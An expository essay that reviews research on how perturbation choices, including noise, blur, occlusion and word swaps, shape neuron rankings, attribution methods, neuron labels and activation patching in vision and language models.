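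Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with nine networks and four datasets in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They retrained networks on altered pictures that had increased coverage, and separately on altered pictures that hadn't, and found no significant difference in the quality of the retrained networks. Their study replicated and extended *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020). Researchers have since proposed other criteria, which are also contested. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review a newer layer-by-layer version in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

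This criticism leaves most of the Jaccard result intact, because blur and rotation can activate different neurons whether or not activating more neurons makes a better test. But when Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the DeepTest and DeepXplore software, many of the driving scenes came out completely white, a problem that could also affect the Jaccard distances. Stacked transformations are the most likely cause in DeepTest. The Jaccard distances come from single transformations, so they may have been affected less. Still, a contrast gain of 3 would erase most of the detail in a bright scene. If the 70,000 pictures included many like that, some of the distances compare a driving scene with a nearly blank picture.

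Yang and colleagues also found that the type of perturbation explains less than researchers had thought. Some test methods search for alterations that raise coverage, including blur and rotation. Others use gradients to calculate small pixel changes that will fool the network. Retraining on pictures from one group doesn't repair the mistakes that the other finds. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to the blurs and rotations. But when Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage methods to pixel changes, retraining on the gradient-based pictures still didn't repair the mistakes that the coverage methods found. So two sets of pixel changes can affect a network differently, depending on how the experimenter chose them.

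### Active neurons and the output

An active neuron doesn't necessarily affect the output, as h3 in the three-neuron example showed. In DeepTest, neuron counts are a poor guide to steering in two of the three systems. Across the pictures, the rank correlation between the share of neurons active and the steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch, but −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Tian and colleagues emphasise that all three correlations are statistically significant, but with this many pictures even a negligible one can be. A correlation of −0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranks.

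The steering errors are better evidence that the type of perturbation affects the output, though they don't show which neurons were responsible. With simulated fog, DeepTest reported 4,112 errors for Rambo, 201 for Chauffeur and 135 for Epoch. With simulated rain, it reported 650 for Chauffeur, 64 for Epoch and 27 for Rambo. A manual check found that some of the reported errors were safe steering decisions, but far too few to explain these differences.

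*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) addresses part of this problem by basing a test criterion on the importance of a network's components instead of on activation alone. The distinction also matters for noise, because Singh and Krishna found neurons that responded specifically to speckle noise, but resetting them didn't help.

### Watching individual neurons respond

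DeepTest reports only totals and overlaps. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web application that shows how individual neurons respond while the user alters a picture. The picture comes from a three-dimensional model of an object, such as a dog or a racing car. The user moves sliders to rotate the object, remove its surface texture, blur the background or make any of more than 20 other changes. The application immediately updates the network's top five predictions and the activation maps of the selected neurons.

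Because the computer renders the scene, the user can change one property and leave the others alone. For instance, the user can remove the dog's texture without changing its outline, or rotate the dog without leaving black corners in the picture.

The main network in Perturber is Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). When Sietzen and colleagues removed a dog's texture, two neurons associated with dogs became less active and the network's prediction changed to "piggy bank". Rotating a racing car strongly changed the activations of two neurons that respond to patterns at particular angles. These examples show that neurons can respond to specific kinds of change, but not how common such neurons are, because the application displays only small preselected groups out of thousands of neurons.

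Perturber also lets users compare the standard network with versions that have had further training. One version underwent adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures deliberately altered to fool it. Both versions started from the standard network's weights so that each neuron would keep roughly the same role and users could compare its activations across networks.

The adversarially trained version still classified the untextured dog as a dog, specifically a Siberian husky. In another demonstration, Sietzen and colleagues altered a picture of a fire engine so that the standard network classified it as a badger. Some animal-related neurons in the standard network became more active, while the activity of the corresponding neurons in the adversarially trained network hardly changed.

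Five machine-learning researchers then tried the application, and some of them noticed that the adversarially trained network was unexpectedly sensitive to rotation, zooming and changes of background. These observations were preliminary, because three of the five were also co-authors of the paper and all five looked at only a few rendered scenes. Sietzen and colleagues then tested them on ResNet-50. On photographs with misleading backgrounds, the standard network identified 22.3% of the objects and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, when guessing would give 11.1%. For three of the four models they tested, turning the object also changed the adversarially trained network's scores more than the standard network's.

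These are measurements of the networks' outputs, so they don't establish that particular neurons caused the weaknesses. But the comparison suggests that a neuron's response to a perturbation depends on how the network was trained as well as on the perturbation. Someone who chose noise to study neurons in a standard network might need a different perturbation for a robust version of the same network, because noise may barely affect the robust version's neurons.

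### Perturbations of equal size at different frequencies

Yin and colleagues (2019) avoided DeepTest's problem of unequal strengths by keeping the size of the perturbation fixed. They added a single wave pattern to each picture and repeated the experiment for every spatial frequency and direction. They measured size by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 pictures the norm was 4, equivalent to a typical change of about 32 grey levels out of 255. They then plotted the network's error rate for each pattern as a map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

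The maps differed greatly between networks trained in different ways. Training on noisy or adversarial pictures made networks less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues used noise limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained one.

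This trade-off also appeared with more familiar perturbations. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 54% to 83% on pictures with randomly corrupted pixels, but lowered it from 82% to 57% on pictures with altered contrast. Sensitivity also depends on the training pictures. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) applied the same method to a CIFAR-10 network and found it sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while a network trained on photographs of house numbers of the same size was sensitive only to low frequencies.

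Yin and colleagues also made maps for the layers inside a network. For each wave pattern *U*, they calculated

layer sensitivity = average over pictures of ‖z(X) − z(X + rvU)‖

where z(X) is the list of all activations in the layer for picture X, *v* is the size of the perturbation and *r* is randomly +1 or −1. The double bars again mean the norm. This combines the whole layer into one number, so it can't show whether two patterns affect the same neurons. If a coarse pattern changes two neurons by 3 and 0, and a fine pattern changes them by 0 and 3, the layer sensitivity is 3 for both.

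Recording the size and sign of each neuron's response separately, with perturbations of matched strength, would answer the question directly. Correlation would not work because each picture has only two possible copies for a given pattern, one with the wave added and one with it subtracted. With two points, the correlation is 1 if the neuron and the output change in the same direction and −1 if they change in opposite directions, so every neuron that changes along with the output gets the same absolute correlation. For small perturbations, the correlation formula could combine the recorded responses to predict the neurons' ranking under any noise made of independent waves, without running the network on new copies.

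Such predictions might not extend to realistic perturbations with the same frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as simulated fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as they expected, but it got worse at recognising pictures in fog. At the heaviest fog setting, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for a network with ordinary training.

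## What changes as the perturbation gets stronger?

DeepTest compared blurs and shears without matching their strength, so part of the difference it found may come from strength alone. According to the small-perturbation formula, doubling the noise shouldn't change a ranking, but this holds only while the network responds linearly. With stronger perturbations, both the ranking and what it measures can change.

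| Strength | What the correlation reflects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Gradients of the neuron and the output at the original picture | It misses neurons whose effect on the output is saturated |
| Moderate | Gradients averaged over a neighbourhood of the picture | The average may not describe any one picture in the neighbourhood |
| Large | Responses to pictures unlike any in the training data | Neurons respond to the noise itself, and the output drifts towards an unrelated class |

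The boundaries between these ranges depend on the network, the picture and the type of perturbation, so they can't be set at a fixed number of grey levels. Researchers who add noise for causal tracing also have to choose how strong to make it.

### Two inputs that can each produce the full output

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a tiny network to show how small perturbations can miss what matters. It has two inputs, i1 and i2, one hidden neuron *h* and an output *y*:

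h = max(0, 1 − i1 − i2),  y = 1 − h

When both inputs are 1, *h* is 0 and *y* is 1. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves *y* at 1, and *y* falls to 0 only when both are 0. The gradient when both inputs are 1 is also zero, because i1 + i2 is 2 and *y* stops rising once the sum reaches 1. Something similar could happen in a photograph of a dog if the ears or the muzzle alone were enough for the full "dog" score.

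Random noise on both inputs can reveal their effect if it is strong enough. Suppose a third input has a small effect that isn't saturated, so the output is y + 0.1 × i3, and three neurons each copy one input. All three inputs start at 1 and receive independent Gaussian noise. With many copies, the correlations with the output are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Copies in which i1 + i2 falls below 1 | Neurons copying i1 and i2 | Neuron copying i3 |
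|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically none | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 24% | 0.48 | 0.20 |

With weak noise, the third neuron gets a perfect score, although setting it to zero lowers the output by only 0.1. The first two neurons score 0, although setting both to zero together lowers the output by 1. With the strongest noise, the first two score higher than the third. At the middle level, the scores of the first two depend on about 4 copies in 50, so a second set of copies could easily give a different order.

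However, noise strong enough to get past saturation may also put the picture out of distribution. In the bottom row, the noise is as large as the inputs, and a photograph with that much noise would be hard to recognise.

Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT, a method that uses no noise. It compares the picture with a reference input and divides the change in output among the inputs. If the reference is i1 = i2 = 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, and each input gets a contribution of 0.5. The researcher chooses a reference instead of a noise level. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes using several references.

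They also describe a problem with gradients at a single point. A ReLU neuron that subtracts 10 from its input outputs 0 until the input exceeds 10. As the input passes 10, the product of gradient and input jumps from 0 to just over 10, although the neuron's output has barely changed. Two almost identical pictures can therefore get very different explanations.

Moderate noise smooths out such jumps by averaging the gradients on both sides. But in the two-input example with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gradient of *y* is 0 on 92% of the copies and 1 on the other 8%, so the average, 0.08, isn't the gradient on any copy.

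### Noise can change a neuron's label

Noise that is hard to see can change how researchers interpret a neuron. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) tested two methods that assign each neuron a concept, such as "bus" or "bed". Network Dissection finds where a neuron is most active in a large collection of labelled pictures and picks the concept whose regions overlap most with those places. MILAN writes a short description of the pictures that activate the neuron most.

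The experiment added noise to every picture used to label the neurons, not to copies of one image. The table shows the share of neurons whose label changed in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained to recognise scenes.

| Standard deviation (pixels from 0 to 1) | Same, in grey levels out of 255 | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
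| 0.03 | 7.7 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.04 | 10.2 | 13.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The researchers describe the pictures as visually unchanged even at a noise level of 0.05. The 2017 input-resampling study used similar noise, at a level of 0.1. If that figure was a standard deviation, a mid-grey pixel typically changed by about 13 levels.

A neuron's label can change even when its behaviour barely does. If its overlap is 0.101 with "bus" and 0.100 with "car", a tiny shift is enough to switch the label. The MILAN figures also depend on the rule for deciding whether two descriptions differ. Srivastava and colleagues used an automatic similarity score and set the cut-off by checking 500 pairs by hand. Under this rule, a change from "plants" to "green grass" counts as a new label. I'd therefore put more weight on the Network Dissection column.

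Noise also changes more labels in deeper layers. With Gaussian noise of 0.05, Network Dissection gave different labels to about 18% of neurons in the thirteenth convolutional layer, 6% in the tenth and under 1% in the seventh. The 2017 study used layers 3 to 9, where labels are probably fairly stable. However, its network had a different task, and a neuron's rank could change even if its label doesn't.

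The type of noise also mattered. At a noise level of 0.05, Bernoulli noise, in which each random number takes one of two values, changed 42% of the Network Dissection labels in the last layer, while uniform noise changed 22%.

### Designed changes and adversarial patterns

Srivastava and colleagues then searched for changes to the pictures that would alter a neuron's label. Their algorithm lowers the neuron's activation on its current concept and raises it on another. By altering fewer than 10% of the pictures by at most 2 grey levels, it changed 71% of the Network Dissection labels it targeted in the last layer. With a limit of 4 grey levels, it changed 96%. Giving a neuron a particular new label was harder, and succeeded for 8% of neurons with a limit of 2 grey levels and 57% with a limit of 6. In one case, they changed a neuron's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of 63,296 pictures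 by up to 3 grey levels.

Random noise of about 2.6 grey levels on every picture changed only 0.8% of the labels. Designed changes are much more effective because most of the random noise is in directions that have little or no effect on the label. Suppose a quantity depends linearly on the 150,528 values of a colour picture. A change of the same overall size as the noise, but exactly along the gradient, typically moves that quantity about 388 times as far as the noise does, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values.

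Fong and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Fong and Vedaldi that searches for the most effective perturbations usually produce "pathological" ones, which trigger adversarial effects. These perturbations exploit weaknesses in the network and don't reveal how it normally recognises the object in the image.

Fong and Vedaldi penalised masks that were large or irregular, so the result depended on how heavily they weighted each penalty against the class score, and these quantities have no common unit. Fong and colleagues instead fixed the area of the mask, allowed only smooth shapes, and searched for the mask with the greatest effect. Repeating the search at several areas shows how the effect grows with the size of the perturbation. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best-chosen 15% of the picture sharp and blurring the rest gave a higher class score than the original picture.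 Blurring a well-chosen 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything, so enlarging the blur further would have added little.

A researcher who tries many perturbations and keeps the one that changes the output most is running a crude version of such a search, and the resulting ranking may favour neurons that respond to that weakness. Making copies with random noise doesn't involve this kind of search.

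### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Large perturbations can distort the output even when no one has searched for ones that do. Missingness bias is the error that occurs when a researcher covers part of a picture to simulate its absence and the network responds to the covering. Jain, Salman and colleagues studied it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet pictures.

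With a random half of the squares blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were covered. It was probably responding to the mask, since a picture full of black squares looks a little like a crossword.

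Losing part of the object doesn't fully explain these errors, because predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues started by covering the squares that seemed least relevant. With a quarter of the picture covered, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. A version of VGG-16, the architecture in the 2017 neuron study, behaved similarly. Filling the squares with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels didn't solve the problem. A strong blur reduced it, although blurring leaves some of the original information visible.

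Vision transformers offer another way to remove a region. They convert each patch of the picture into a list of numbers called a token. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so the researcher can drop the tokens for the unwanted region. A small vision transformer tested this way usually kept its prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing. When the prediction did change, the new class tended to be related to the old one.

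Jain and colleagues also blacked out squares for the transformer, to separate the effect of dropping tokens from that of the architecture. The bias was much smaller than in ResNet-50 but larger than with dropped tokens, so the architecture and dropping tokens both seem to help. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring dropped tokens, which is that a convolutional network needs a complete image, so a researcher has to fill in any removed part with something.

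Missingness bias could distort a ranking of neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to the corners of black squares and has activations of 0, 2, 4 and 6 on four copies with more and more squares. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the absolute correlation between activation and probability is 1. The neuron would top the ranking, although it is inactive on the original photograph. Ablating it on the original photograph would expose the mistake, but ablating it on the altered copies might not, because it could influence the output there by raising the score for "crossword puzzle".

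The bias also makes explanations harder to check. Jain and colleagues produced LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the regions ranked most important overlapped between colours hardly more than randomly chosen ones. They then covered each explanation's highest-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, random explanations did about as well as LIME and masks from Fong and Vedaldi's method. On the transformer with dropped tokens, the LIME explanations made for that model clearly did best.

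### Can the bias be corrected?

Jain and colleagues largely removed the bias from ResNet-50 by retraining it on pictures with half the squares blacked out. But the retrained network's neurons may not play the same roles as those in the original.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction called MCal that leaves the network unchanged. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after covering:

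bias = Σ p′ × ln(p′ ÷ p)

Here *p* is the share of predictions for a class on the original pictures, *p′* is its share on the covered ones, and the sum runs over the classes. If a network predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on the originals, but 20% and 80% of the time on covered pictures, the bias is 0.19. If the shares don't change, the bias is 0.

Sridhar and colleagues report that predictions for their brain scans still drifted towards "healthy" when they avoided blacking out the central patches, where tumours were most likely. Hidden tumours therefore probably don't explain all of the drift. Their network was a vision transformer, so choosing a transformer isn't enough to avoid the problem.

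MCal multiplies the network's class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. It fits these numbers so that the corrected prediction on a covered picture matches the network's original prediction on the uncovered one. The bias varies with the share of the picture covered, so using a separate correction for each share worked best. In tests on medical pictures, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. It may work less well with many classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full matrix and constants would contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn about overfitting in such cases.

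In a neuron ranking, MCal would correct only the output column of the table. The hidden neurons would still respond to the black squares. When the covered share of the image is fixed, shifting and rescaling a single class score wouldn't change its correlations. MCal can change them because it mixes the scores of different classes, but nobody seems to have tested whether that improves a ranking.

### The "Bubbles" dispute in vision science

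Vision scientists had a similar argument in the early 2000s about methods for studying people. In 2001, Gosselin and Schyns introduced Bubbles, a method in which a viewer sees small parts of a picture through randomly placed, soft-edged holes. The researcher records which parts were visible when the viewer answered correctly. In an older method, reverse correlation, the viewer sees the whole picture with random pixel noise, and the researcher correlates the noise at each location with the viewer's answers. Reverse correlation closely resembles the activation-output correlation, with a person's answer in place of the neuron's activation.

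Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, raised a theoretical and a practical objection. The theoretical one uses a simple model of a viewer who chooses between two pictures by multiplying the brightness at each location by a weight and adding up the results, with some internal noise. Reverse correlation recovers the weights, up to a constant factor. Bubbles recovers each weight multiplied by the difference between the two pictures at that location, and then blurs the result twice. If the weights are 3 and 2, and the pictures differ by 1 at the first location and 0 at the second, Bubbles gives 3 and 0 before blurring. It misses the second location even though the viewer uses it, much as LIME missed the dark corner of the handwritten digit.

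The practical objection is that people may look at fragments differently than at whole images. Murray and Gold asked three people whether a square was "fat" or "thin". Only four clipped circles marked the square's corners, creating the illusion of edges between them. Earlier work with pixel noise had shown that people used whole vertical sides of the square, including the illusory parts. Murray and Gold expected the small holes of the Bubbles method to weaken the illusion, and they report that the method drastically changed viewers' strategies.

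Gosselin and Schyns replied that the linear model was too simple for human vision. According to Murray and Gold's *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004), Gosselin and Schyns accepted the equation but argued that with single-pixel holes, a researcher could recover the weights by dividing by the known difference between the pictures. Murray and Gold answered that this is impossible at locations where the difference is zero and unreliable where it is small, and that people do use such locations.

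Gosselin and Schyns also reported that viewers recognised faces in roughly the same way with Bubbles and with pixel noise. Murray and Gold disputed the analysis and pointed out that finding no problem in one task doesn't refute the fat-thin result. In a further experiment, Gosselin and Schyns used 400 to 700 very small holes, and their results suggested that viewers kept the same strategy as the number of holes changed. Murray and Gold found this plausible, but noted that earlier studies had used about 25 larger holes.

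Murray and Gold showed that Bubbles recovers less about a linear viewer and can change what people do in at least one task. Gosselin and Schyns made a reasonable case that many tiny holes cause less disruption, and Murray and Gold agreed. The two pairs still disagreed about how far to trust the method as researchers normally used it. Researchers have continued to use Bubbles. For example, *Potentiated early neural responses to fearful faces are not driven by specific face parts* (2023) related brain responses to the visible parts of faces.

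Murray and Gold recommended multiplicative Gaussian noise as an alternative to large holes because it leaves part of every region visible. Their argument gives some support to the 2017 neuron study's use of this noise rather than occlusion.

Covering part of a picture doesn't change a trained network's weights, but it can change which neurons the output depends on. In the two-input example, covering i1 makes the output depend entirely on i2, and covering i2 does the reverse. A ranking based on copies with large holes could therefore give both neurons high scores, although the network can do without either one on the original picture. That ranking would be useful for finding every feature that could support the decision, but misleading for predicting the effect of removing one of the neurons.

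## Does restoring activations remove the dependence on the perturbation?

In activation patching, also called causal tracing, the researcher corrupts the input, restores one activation to its original value, and measures how much of the original output returns. A neuron can't score highly just by varying along with the output, as the fur channel did in the blurred photograph of a dog. But the same component can still score differently depending on how the researcher corrupts the input.

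### Three runs of the network

1. In the clean run, the network processes the original input, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered copy.
3. In the patched run, it processes the altered copy again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved clean value. Later layers then compute as usual.

The score compares the outputs of the three runs:

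recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 on a photograph and 0.10 on a noisy copy. If restoring one channel raises the probability to 0.50, it recovers 0.40 of the 0.80 that was lost, so the recovered fraction is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5. A fraction of 1 means that restoring this channel alone brings back the whole output, 0 means that it changes nothing, and a negative fraction means that it lowers the probability further.

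Researchers can restore a single neuron or a much larger part of a network. Singh and Krishna restored 64 neurons at a time in their radar network. Most of the experiments below restore larger parts of transformers, so they test the method but not rankings of single neurons.

In the best-known early example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how language models, which predict the next word of a text, complete facts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) of the subject's name. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a gap that the paper gives as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the last layers at the end of the sentence had a strong effect, as expected, because the model's answer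 comes directly from them. The new finding was that restoring an earlier point, the last token of the subject's name around layer 15, also had a strong effect. Restoring everything the model had computed for that token in that layer raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, a recovered fraction of 0.47. However, the paper's appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would make the fraction about 0.35.

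### How the corruption enters the score

The three-neuron network from earlier shows what patching does and doesn't fix. Its output is 2×h1 + h2 + 0×h3, and h3 always copies h2. Suppose the activations on the clean picture are 5, 2 and 2, so the output is 12. One corruption lowers h2 and h3 to 0 but leaves h1 alone, so the output is 10. Another lowers all three to 0, so the output is 0.

| Restored neuron | Recovered fraction when only h2 and h3 fell | Recovered fraction when all three fell |
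|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| h2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron h3, whose perfect correlation was misleading, now correctly scores 0 with both corruptions. But h1 and h2 swap places from one corruption to the other. In a linear network, restoring a neuron changes the output by the neuron's weight times the change the corruption made to its activation. The weight is a fixed property of the network, but the change in activation depends on the corruption, so the score does too. Conductance depends on its baseline image in the same way. In the linear case, the recovered fraction is the neuron's conductance, with the corrupted image as the baseline, divided by the total change in the output.

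When the output depends on two neurons being active together, a neuron's score also depends on whether the corruption lowers the other one. Suppose the output equals the smaller of two activations, both of which are 2 on the clean image. If the corruption lowers both to 0, restoring either one alone leaves the output at 0, so both neurons score 0. If it lowers only one to 0, restoring that neuron brings back the whole output, so it scores 1.

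Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such pairs to AND gates. They point out that the opposite experiment, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, would find both neurons. Restoring activations works better for neurons that can substitute for each other, because restoring either one brings the output back, while corrupting only one leaves the output unchanged, as with ablation in the earlier example.

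When the corruption is weak, the denominator is small and the recovered fraction is sensitive to small errors. If milder noise lowers the probability of "dog" only from 0.90 to 0.88, and restoring the channel raises it to 0.89, the recovered fraction is again 0.5. But an error of 0.01 in the patched probability would move the fraction to 0 or 1.

### Noise and word swaps in language models

Meng and colleagues ran into this problem when they reduced the standard deviation of their noise from three times that of the word embeddings to the same as the embeddings. The weaker noise did so little damage that they could hardly tell which components restored the output. They also tried uniform noise, and Gaussian noise with the same averages and covariances as real word embeddings. Both produced smaller effects but similar patterns, and so did corrupting an extra word after the subject. They concluded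 that their findings were robust to the form of the noise.

Heimersheim and Nanda later cautioned that the method is highly sensitive to the noise level. They report that with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves almost nothing to restore.

All the alternatives that Meng and colleagues tried were forms of noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with word swaps, such as replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". A swap leaves a sentence that is as ordinary as the original and has its own correct answer. Using 145 pairs of facts, they restored GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in groups of five layers. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but hardly at all with word swaps.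 When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps.

Restoring several layers together also strengthened the peak. With noise, restoring three, five or ten adjacent layers together had 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring each one separately. A group's score therefore can't be divided among its layers, and the same could be true of a group of neurons.

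Zhang and Nanda think that noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but they explicitly avoid claiming that the results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise also doesn't always give the higher peak. When they tested GPT-J, a larger language model, on addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers in the question gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. So a researcher can't correct for noise by dividing every score by a fixed factor.

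### A helpful component that scored as harmful

The corruption can also change which components look important. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small, a smaller version of the same model, should complete with "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" and restored attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. These are the heads they detected when they measured the probability of "Mary", with each head identified by its layer and its number within the layer:

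| Corruption | Restoring the head helps | Restoring the head hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Head 0.10 is the most worrying entry. Earlier research had found that it helps the model by detecting that "John" appears twice, but with noise it scored as harmful. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. They suspect that the noise broke the head, because it is in the model's first layer and receives the noisy embedding directly.

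Zhang and Nanda also found signs of damage in later layers. Some attention heads copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. On clean sentences, these heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they give "Mary" 0.26 and "John" 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the whole output after a word swap but only 0.49 of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda describe this as tentative evidence that noise both removes information and disrupts how the model uses it.

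Part of the disagreement in the table comes from measuring probability. After a word swap, the probability of "Mary" is 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. After noise, the probability is 0.13, so restoring the head can lower it further. This is why head 11.10 appears only in the second row. When Zhang and Nanda measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", they found the same heads with both corruptions, except for 3.0, which appeared only with noise.

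The choice of output didn't remove the disagreement in every task. GPT-2 small also had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads detected by the two corruptions as mostly disjoint, which is a little strong for the difference in scores. On that measure, each corruption detected five helpful heads, and three heads were in both sets. But noise also detected three harmful heads, while replacing the year with 1701 detected none. One of those harmful heads, head 6.1, counted as helpful when they used probability with the same noise.

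These experiments used models with at most six billion parameters, all released by 2021. Scores for newer models would still depend on the corruption because of how scores are calculated, but those models may be more or less sensitive to noise.

### A different corruption can ask a different question

Two corruptions may give different results without either being wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching traces only the difference between the clean and corrupted inputs. For the sentence "The Colosseum is in", replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" finds the components that deal with the landmark. Translating the sentence into Italian finds those that represent its language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds those that select which fact to recall. A component could therefore score 1 in one of these experiments and 0 in another.

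The result even depends on which word is replaced. Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three heads that copy the answer when they corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every combination of corruption method and output measure.

A researcher who swaps one word for another can state what changed. Noise on a word's embedding alters many properties at once, so it's harder to say what the resulting scores measure. Photographs have the same problem, and a meaningful replacement is harder to make for a photograph than for a word.

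### Noise levels in a model that answers questions about images

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the method to BLIP, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it about colours and corrupted the embeddings of the image patches by multiplying them by random noise with a mean of 1 and an adjustable standard deviation.

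Palit and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs each. The recovered fraction, averaged over all layers and tokens, tended to fall as the noise rose, but it was negative at a few noise levels and barely changed at very high ones. They ask why performance doesn't fall steadily with noise but don't answer the question.

They settled on a standard deviation of 5 because patching becomes trivial if the noise is too weak, and nothing can restore the answer if it is too strong. That is a reasonable way to choose the noise level, but it doesn't make the corrupted input realistic. About 42% of random numbers with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 are negative, so the noise often reverses the sign of what it multiplies.

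With this noise, restoring activations in the part of BLIP that processes the question had a large effect only in the last of its 12 layers. In the part that produces the answer, restoring the last three layers had the largest effect. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the image and the question separately until late in the network, or that its final layers may override weaker effects from earlier ones. The noise could also have produced this pattern.

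### Replacing noise with pairs of photographs

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, tested BLIP with a different kind of corruption. Their method, NOTICE, uses pairs of real photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between two answers, one of which matches the clean photograph. They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a larger vision-language model, and drew the pairs from three collections:

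| Collection | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | The subject, the action or the object |
| MIT-States | The state of an object, such as its colour, shape or texture |
| Facial Expressions | The emotion on a face |

Restoring the feed-forward layers had its main effects in the early and middle layers of both models with image pairs, but only the last layer stood out with Gaussian noise. This makes it more likely that noise contributed to the late-layer pattern in the 2023 study, although that study restored a token's whole state instead of its feed-forward layers.

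Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because earlier studies of transformers also found the middle layers important. But an image model doesn't have to work the same way. They also say Zhang and Nanda showed that noise can give illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda didn't go that far. Their better argument is based on an experiment in which they used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to change one property of a photograph. The edited pictures and the real pairs, two different ways of making a meaningful change, gave very similar results, which differed from the results with noise.

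The pairs aren't perfectly controlled. The puppy and the goat lie on different grass, and a happy face and an angry face may belong to different people. Golovanevsky and colleagues accept some background variation because vision transformers can recognise objects in many settings. If the background affects the answer, this variation could still raise the score of a component that responds to the background. Editing a single photograph avoids this, but the generator sometimes adds errors, such as extra fingers on a hand.

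The researchers also corrupted the text, by replacing the answer options in the question, and looked for attention heads with large effects in all three collections. They call these heads "universal". The number of heads depended on which input they had corrupted:

| Model | Only with a corrupted image | Only with corrupted text | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

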